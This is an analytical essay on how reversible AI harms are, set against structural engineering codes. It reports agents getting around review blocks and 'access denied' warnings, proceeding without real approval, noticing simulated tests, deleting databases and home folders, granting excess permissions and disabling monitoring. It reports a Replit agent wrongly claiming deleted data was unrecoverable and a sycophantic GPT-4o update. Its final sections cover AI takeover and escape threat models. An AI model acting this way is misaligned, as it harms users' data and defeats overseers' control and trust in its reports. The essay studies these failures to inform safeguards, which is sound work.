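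Switching from Sol to Astra reduced the rate more than adding the policy did. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, and adding the policy reduced Astra's rate only slightly. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so it probably avoided many of the mistakes that a request for confirmation would have caught. These rates are much higher than a typical user would see because OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult.

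Asking for approval also protects nobody if the agent goes ahead without an answer. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges that prohibited attacks on internet targets. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes proceeded after only automated messages (27%), and its reasoning sometimes showed that it had recognised these messages as automated. Astra also often considered that the setting might be simulated, which makes it harder to know what it would do in a real one.

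A refusal can similarly fail if the model tries to get around it. In one set of OpenAI tests, each run began just after Auto-review had blocked a command. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning from the software, such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes.

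### Training agents not to destroy data

OpenAI also trains models to avoid destructive actions. It found that its coding models were more likely to attempt them when they came across edits that a user had made while they were working. While training GPT-5.3-Codex, it therefore simulated a user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits intact. According to OwnYourAI, the score for avoiding destructive actions on the accompanying test rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the score is the share of tests passed, the failure rate fell from about a third to about an eighth.

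*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) cites OpenAI's June 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6, which found a higher rate of destructive behaviour in an internal simulation for Sol (0.019%) than for GPT-5.5 (0.003%). If these are rates per task, a million tasks would lead to about 190 destructive acts with Sol and 30 with GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to Sol pushing too hard to finish the task and treating actions as allowed unless they were clearly prohibited.

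For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had another model flag misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). These figures include misbehaviour other than destruction, so they are not comparable with the June figures.

OpenAI defines severity 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Deleting cloud data without approval qualifies, but so does switching off a monitoring system, which someone can switch back on. In one flagged case, Astra gave a scheduled helper more permissions than the task needed, and an administrator who noticed could withdraw them. The scale therefore measures how far the agent exceeded its authority, and a count of these flags does not show how much of the damage would have been permanent.

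### Three cases

The three cases below differ in who could still correct the mistake once it had happened.

| Case | What people could undo | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The update itself, within days | Decisions that users had already made on its advice |
| Deleted production databases, July 2025 and July 2026 | The deletion, if a usable copy existed | Any data without a copy |
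| Release of OpenAI's gpt-oss weights, August 2025 | Nothing, once others had downloaded them | The release |

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and the rollback took about a day. OpenAI could do this because the model ran on its own servers and it had kept the old version.

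The weak point was detecting the problem before release. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A small trial helps only if it measures the right thing, and people may well enjoy being flattered. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Withdrawing the update could not reverse what users had done in those few days, just as the tenants of the Seoul tower had still lost a working day after the shaking stopped.

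The second kind of failure took only one command. In July 2026, the software developer Bruno Lemos reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted his "entire production database", the live data a service runs on. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* also describes how Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost almost all the files on his Mac. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records these events as an AI incident with significant data loss.

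Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI. The team investigated a handful of reports and found that Codex most often deleted users' personal files when they had given it full access with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review switched on. The model tried to change HOME, the setting that stores the location of those files, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the files by mistake.

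Seven months earlier, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had made a similar mistake and deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The command, reproduced in Willison (2025), listed three project folders and then, by accident, `~/`, which stands for the user's entire home folder. In both cases, a sandbox that confined the agent to the project would probably have stopped the deletion.

Such a loss can be reversed if a copy of the data exists. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the software company Replit had deleted his production database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it from a snapshot. Replit then announced that it would separate test databases from live ones.

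A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. It warned that attackers could retrain the models to remove their safeguards, and that it could not add protections or revoke access after the release. Even a limited release can become permanent. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum.

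OpenAI could not correct a mistake after release, so it tested for the worst case first. It retrained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might, and found that even this version stayed below High, the lower of the framework's two thresholds. For an irreversible release, this is a better test than testing the model with its safeguards in place. However, OpenAI could test only the methods it knew in 2025, and anyone who finds a better one will still have access to the weights.

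Developers release models more gradually when they keep them on their own servers. Before Astra's launch in September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a group of testers would get its advanced cybersecurity functions first and that access for defensive work would expand later. OpenAI had also restricted access inside the company at first, before letting more of its staff use Astra as a coding agent. Staged release preserves option value because the developer can learn from a small group while it can still withdraw the model. The developer loses that option if someone steals the weights, and OpenAI now encrypts its saved copies of Astra.

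## Does the engineering reasoning carry over to AI harms?

Five conditions let structural codes tolerate a floor that sometimes shakes: the loss is limited, people notice the shaking, the owner has time to act, the building next door is unaffected, and the shaking leaves the means of repair intact. Only some AI harms meet all five.

| Condition | An AI harm that meets it | An AI harm that does not |
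|---|---|---|
| The loss is bounded | An agent with a €100 spending limit buys the wrong item | Someone uses stolen model weights to develop a weapon |
| People notice the harm | A coding agent's edit stops a program from running | A hospital tool fails to flag patients who are ill |
| Repair comes in time | An assistant books next month's meeting for the wrong day | An agent emails medical records to a stranger |
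| Failures are separate | One agent misreads one user's vague instruction | An update gives every copy of a model the same fault |
| The means of repair survive | An agent deletes a file that has a backup elsewhere | An agent deletes a database and its backups |

The size of the loss often depends on where people use the model. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in American infrastructure, contrasts a bank with a water utility. A model failure at the bank might send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, while the failure of an AI control system at the utility might leave the pipes dry. The loss then depends on how long they stay dry and whom they serve.

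The hospital tool in the table is real. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes software from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The doctor gets no warning comparable to a shaking desk, because a patient the tool has missed looks the same on the screen as a patient who is well.

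*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for fully undoing an agent's action. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The emailed medical records fail the last requirement as soon as they arrive. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives a similar example from software, where restoring a file on a developer's computer does not retract a version the company has already released.

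Repairs can also cause new damage, as in Palau. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a colleague's later edit, and then restored the copy saved before the agent began. This erased the colleague's work along with the agent's mistake every time. Merging the versions instead removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge left the file for a person to resolve.

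### When is it worth reviewing an agent's action?

Suppose human review of an action costs 1 and catches 90% of errors. If the error rate is p and an error costs L on average, review is worthwhile when 0.9 × p × L exceeds 1. The table uses assumed costs of 5 for an error that is undone in time and 20,000 for one that becomes permanent.

| Share of errors that become permanent | Average cost of an error | Review pays above an error rate of |
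|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 25 | 4.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 205 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 2,005 | 0.06% |
| All | 20,000 | 0.006% |

If one in ten "reversible" errors goes unnoticed until it is permanent, the threshold falls from 22% to 0.06%. Even one in 4,000 doubles the average cost. If an agent makes mistakes in 2% of its actions, its user can skip review in the first two rows but should review every action in the others. So how often people undo an action in time matters more than whether it can be undone.

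*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) measures recoverability as the chance that someone detects a harm in time multiplied by the chance that they can then repair it. Nagaraj and Lee work for the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity.

Recoverability can also fall just when it matters most. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a customer-service agent that attackers sometimes manipulate. During an attack, recoverability fell from 85% to 25%, the chance of a harmful financial action at each step rose from 0.4% to 18%, and each harm reached two and a half times as far. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true figure was $1,775 because the three changes happened together. (The inputs are illustrative, so the pattern matters more than the amounts.)

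### The case for applying it

The best argument for treating reversible and irreversible actions differently is that people have limited attention, and asking them to review everything leads to what *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls "approval fatigue". Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them irreversible, and gets 1% of each kind wrong. If the costs are the same as before and people undo every reversible error in time, the policies compare as follows.

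| Policy | Cost of review | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 2,050 | 2,050 |
| Review the ten irreversible actions | 10 | 250 | 260 |
| Review everything, catching 90% of errors | 1,000 | 205 | 1,205 |
| Review everything, but tired reviewers catch 50% | 1,000 | 1,025 | 2,025 |

Reviewing everything with tired reviewers is hardly better than reviewing nothing, while reviewing one action in a hundred removes most of the loss.

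Developers also learn from recoverable errors, which was Wildavsky's argument for trial and error. A reversible error that does 5 units of harm is worth tolerating if the lesson from it has more than a 1 in 4,000 chance of preventing a permanent error that does 20,000 units. But the lesson is lost if the developer undoes the damage without finding the cause.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) draws on several moral theories for ethical reasons to tolerate reversible harms more readily, for example because people can make amends and keep their future options. It interprets social contract theory as implying that rational people would reject any system that permits irreversible harm. That seems too strong, since people accept bridges that have a small chance of collapsing.

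The savings in attention are less certain in practice. Waghmare and Sufi applied their reversibility rules to recordings of agents at work and compared them with a simpler rule that requires approval whenever an agent changes something. In 1,209 harmless runs, the reversibility rules would have required approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. The reversibility rules caught all 29 harmful actions, while the simpler rule caught 18, but only because the reversibility rules treated visits to websites as a way for data to leak out. They would save attention if more of an agent's actions could be undone, which depends on developers building in good backups.

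### Where AI differs from floors

Thousands of companies may run the same model, so one fault can appear in all of them at once. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a certain mistake on a given day, and a support team can repair fifty mistakes a day. If the agents fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day, and the team can repair them all that day. If they always fail together, nothing happens on most days, but about once in a hundred days all 1,000 fail and the team has twenty days of work. The average number of failures is the same, but many of the repairs may come too late to undo the harm.

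Nagaraj and Lee found a similar effect when they calculated the reserve needed to cover recoverable losses at the 99% level. The reserve was $2,245 for a single agent and $153 per agent for 256 independent agents, but $782 per agent if all 256 shared one model.

However, a shared fault can be easier to repair. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, whereas a decorator has to fill cracked walls one at a time. Developers can also release an update to a few users first, and companies can have an agent's work reviewed by a different model, which is less likely to make the same mistake. But if 1,000 agents leak private data on the same morning, even an immediate fix only prevents further leaks.

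When harms are hidden, nobody knows the true error rate or how many errors have become permanent. Random audits can help. If one action in a hundred contains a hidden error, an auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen actions has a 95% chance of finding at least one. But this only works if the auditor can recognise the error. A hospital can compare a sepsis tool's predictions with patients' later diagnoses, but it would be much harder to tell whether years of talking to a chatbot had slightly worsened people's judgement.

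Small harms can add up even if each is easy to undo. An agent that takes a million actions and makes mistakes in 1% of them, each causing 5 units of harm, causes 50,000 units in total, which is more than two permanent errors would cause. A limit on total harm deals with this, much as Miner's rule adds up fatigue damage from many small loads.

Small steps that gradually remove people's ability to reverse course are harder to deal with. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour over time, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene. A utility can easily replace one operator it has let go, but after ten years of such decisions it may have nobody left who can run the plant by hand. It could keep a minimum number of trained operators and practise running the plant without AI, although this gives up part of the savings. Pendleton and colleagues essentially make an option-value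 argument for putting safeguards in place now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

Finally, a floor does not resist repair, but an attacker may delete logs to delay detection, and an AI system may itself work around a restriction, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did. Developers can correct the system without its cooperation if they keep backups, logs and the off switch out of its reach. This is a good answer for today's coding agents, but it becomes less reassuring as systems get better at getting past barriers.

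### Proposals for separate limits

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 give agents less freedom when mistakes would be hard to undo. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system for supervising AI agents in which developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. For "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, a second model decides whether approval is needed. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes instead of three.

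| Class | What recovery takes | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act alone |
| Restorable | Putting back the recorded state | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone |

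They assigned 536 software tools to these classes with help from AI, and placed 62% in the first class and 21% in the last. The labels are uncertain, because when Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original label and 67 were in a less recoverable class. Since a small share of permanent errors can change the review threshold so much, sorting mistakes could undo much of the benefit.

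These schemes specify when an agent must ask, but they do not set an acceptable probability of harm as structural codes do. Nagaraj and Lee's approach is closer to the codes. They cap the average financial loss in the worst 1% of sessions, at $2,500 in their example, with similar caps for data exposure and rule-breaking. They separately limit the probability of an irreversible catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 per session.

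That probability corresponds to a β of about 3.1, the same as ISO's lowest 1998 lifetime target for collapse. But a customer-service session is far shorter than the life of a building, and a company may run a million sessions a year. In the simulation, human review could reduce the chance of an irreversible catastrophe to about 0.066% per session, which meets the limit but still means about 660 catastrophes a year at that volume. Keeping the yearly chance of any catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 would require a probability of about one in a billion per session.

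Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that developers should make such actions impossible, for example by denying the agent permission to send irrevocable payments. They also prove that no amount of review or repair can substitute for prevention if the irreversible losses are large enough. The proof assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action, which is too pessimistic for payments that need a person's approval. Their point about the number of sessions is stronger because it does not depend on that assumption.

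Other work on AI risk limits does not sort harms by reversibility. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) bases its limits for misuse on expected harm, so a lasting harm would get a stricter limit only if it was also larger, much as in ISO's 1998 table. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AI limits are still rarely stated as a likelihood and an impact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework referred only to "severe harm" and did not define it.

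### What if there is no second attempt?

Cost optimisation has no clear answer if the loss is unbounded, because every further increase in safety is then justified. In the simple cost model, the best β rises from about 5.1 when a failure costs a million times as much as one unit of β to about 7.3 when it costs a trillion times as much. People who regard human extinction as an unbounded loss need another rule, such as a maximum probability or a decision not to build the system.

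How much this matters depends on whether AI could cause a failure that people cannot correct. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast it transforms society. They want a broad set of defences that includes alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but centres on resilience, which they call the most neglected part.

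If they are right about the pace, many harms should spread slowly enough for institutions to notice and correct them. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could shorten that time, but they report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that advanced agents produced in their first tests. Slow adoption helps less against harms that do not depend on it, such as one group using a stolen model to make a weapon.

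Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take the opposite view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that if people built superhuman AI, they would by default lose control of it. Nobody would then be in a position to learn from the mistake.

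Yudkowsky develops this point in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). One of his examples is Viking 1, a NASA Mars lander that engineers could repair by sending new software from Earth. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, which were the engineers' only means of correcting the error.

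He accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems, but doubts that the lessons will carry over to stronger ones. A weak system that reasons well can infer that it could not win against people, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a stronger one would behave. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they can be trusted with a billion. Having many chances to correct small mistakes does not give people a second chance at the whole project, just as France could lose individual battles in 1940 but could not fight the campaign again.

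In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith agrees that people cannot learn from an existential failure but says this alone doesn't make one likely. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water also gets no second chance if it contains a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People have succeeded at difficult things, such as landing on the moon, on the first attempt by practising where failure does less harm. They might also catch an AI system in a failed attempt to take power and learn from that.

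Carlsmith also suggests trying to ensure that no single AI system could ever take over. He considers it harder to prevent many systems from being able to do so together, even if they don't coordinate. The time between failures therefore matters a great deal. If two systems escape human control six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second escapes, but they may not if the escapes are days apart.

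One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observes that the dispute is largely about how much people can learn from weaker systems, and the essay does not settle that. A Lawfare review of the book calls its central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who claims a loss is irreversible should explain why the realistic routes to recovery would be closed. People who expect recovery should also explain which routes would stay open. The paper also warns against judging policies by the share of catastrophes that become permanent. Suppose a policy cuts the chance of a recoverable catastrophe from 9% to 3% and the chance of a permanent one from 1% to 0.8%. The permanent share rises from 10% to 21%,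 although both risks have fallen.

Structural engineering gives only limited grounds for confidence about AI harms. Engineers can load a beam until it breaks and then build a better one, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test on an AI system capable of taking over. Even for ordinary materials, predictions beyond the range of the tests can be badly wrong, as they were for creep in long bridges. An AI system, unlike concrete, may also behave differently when it is being tested.
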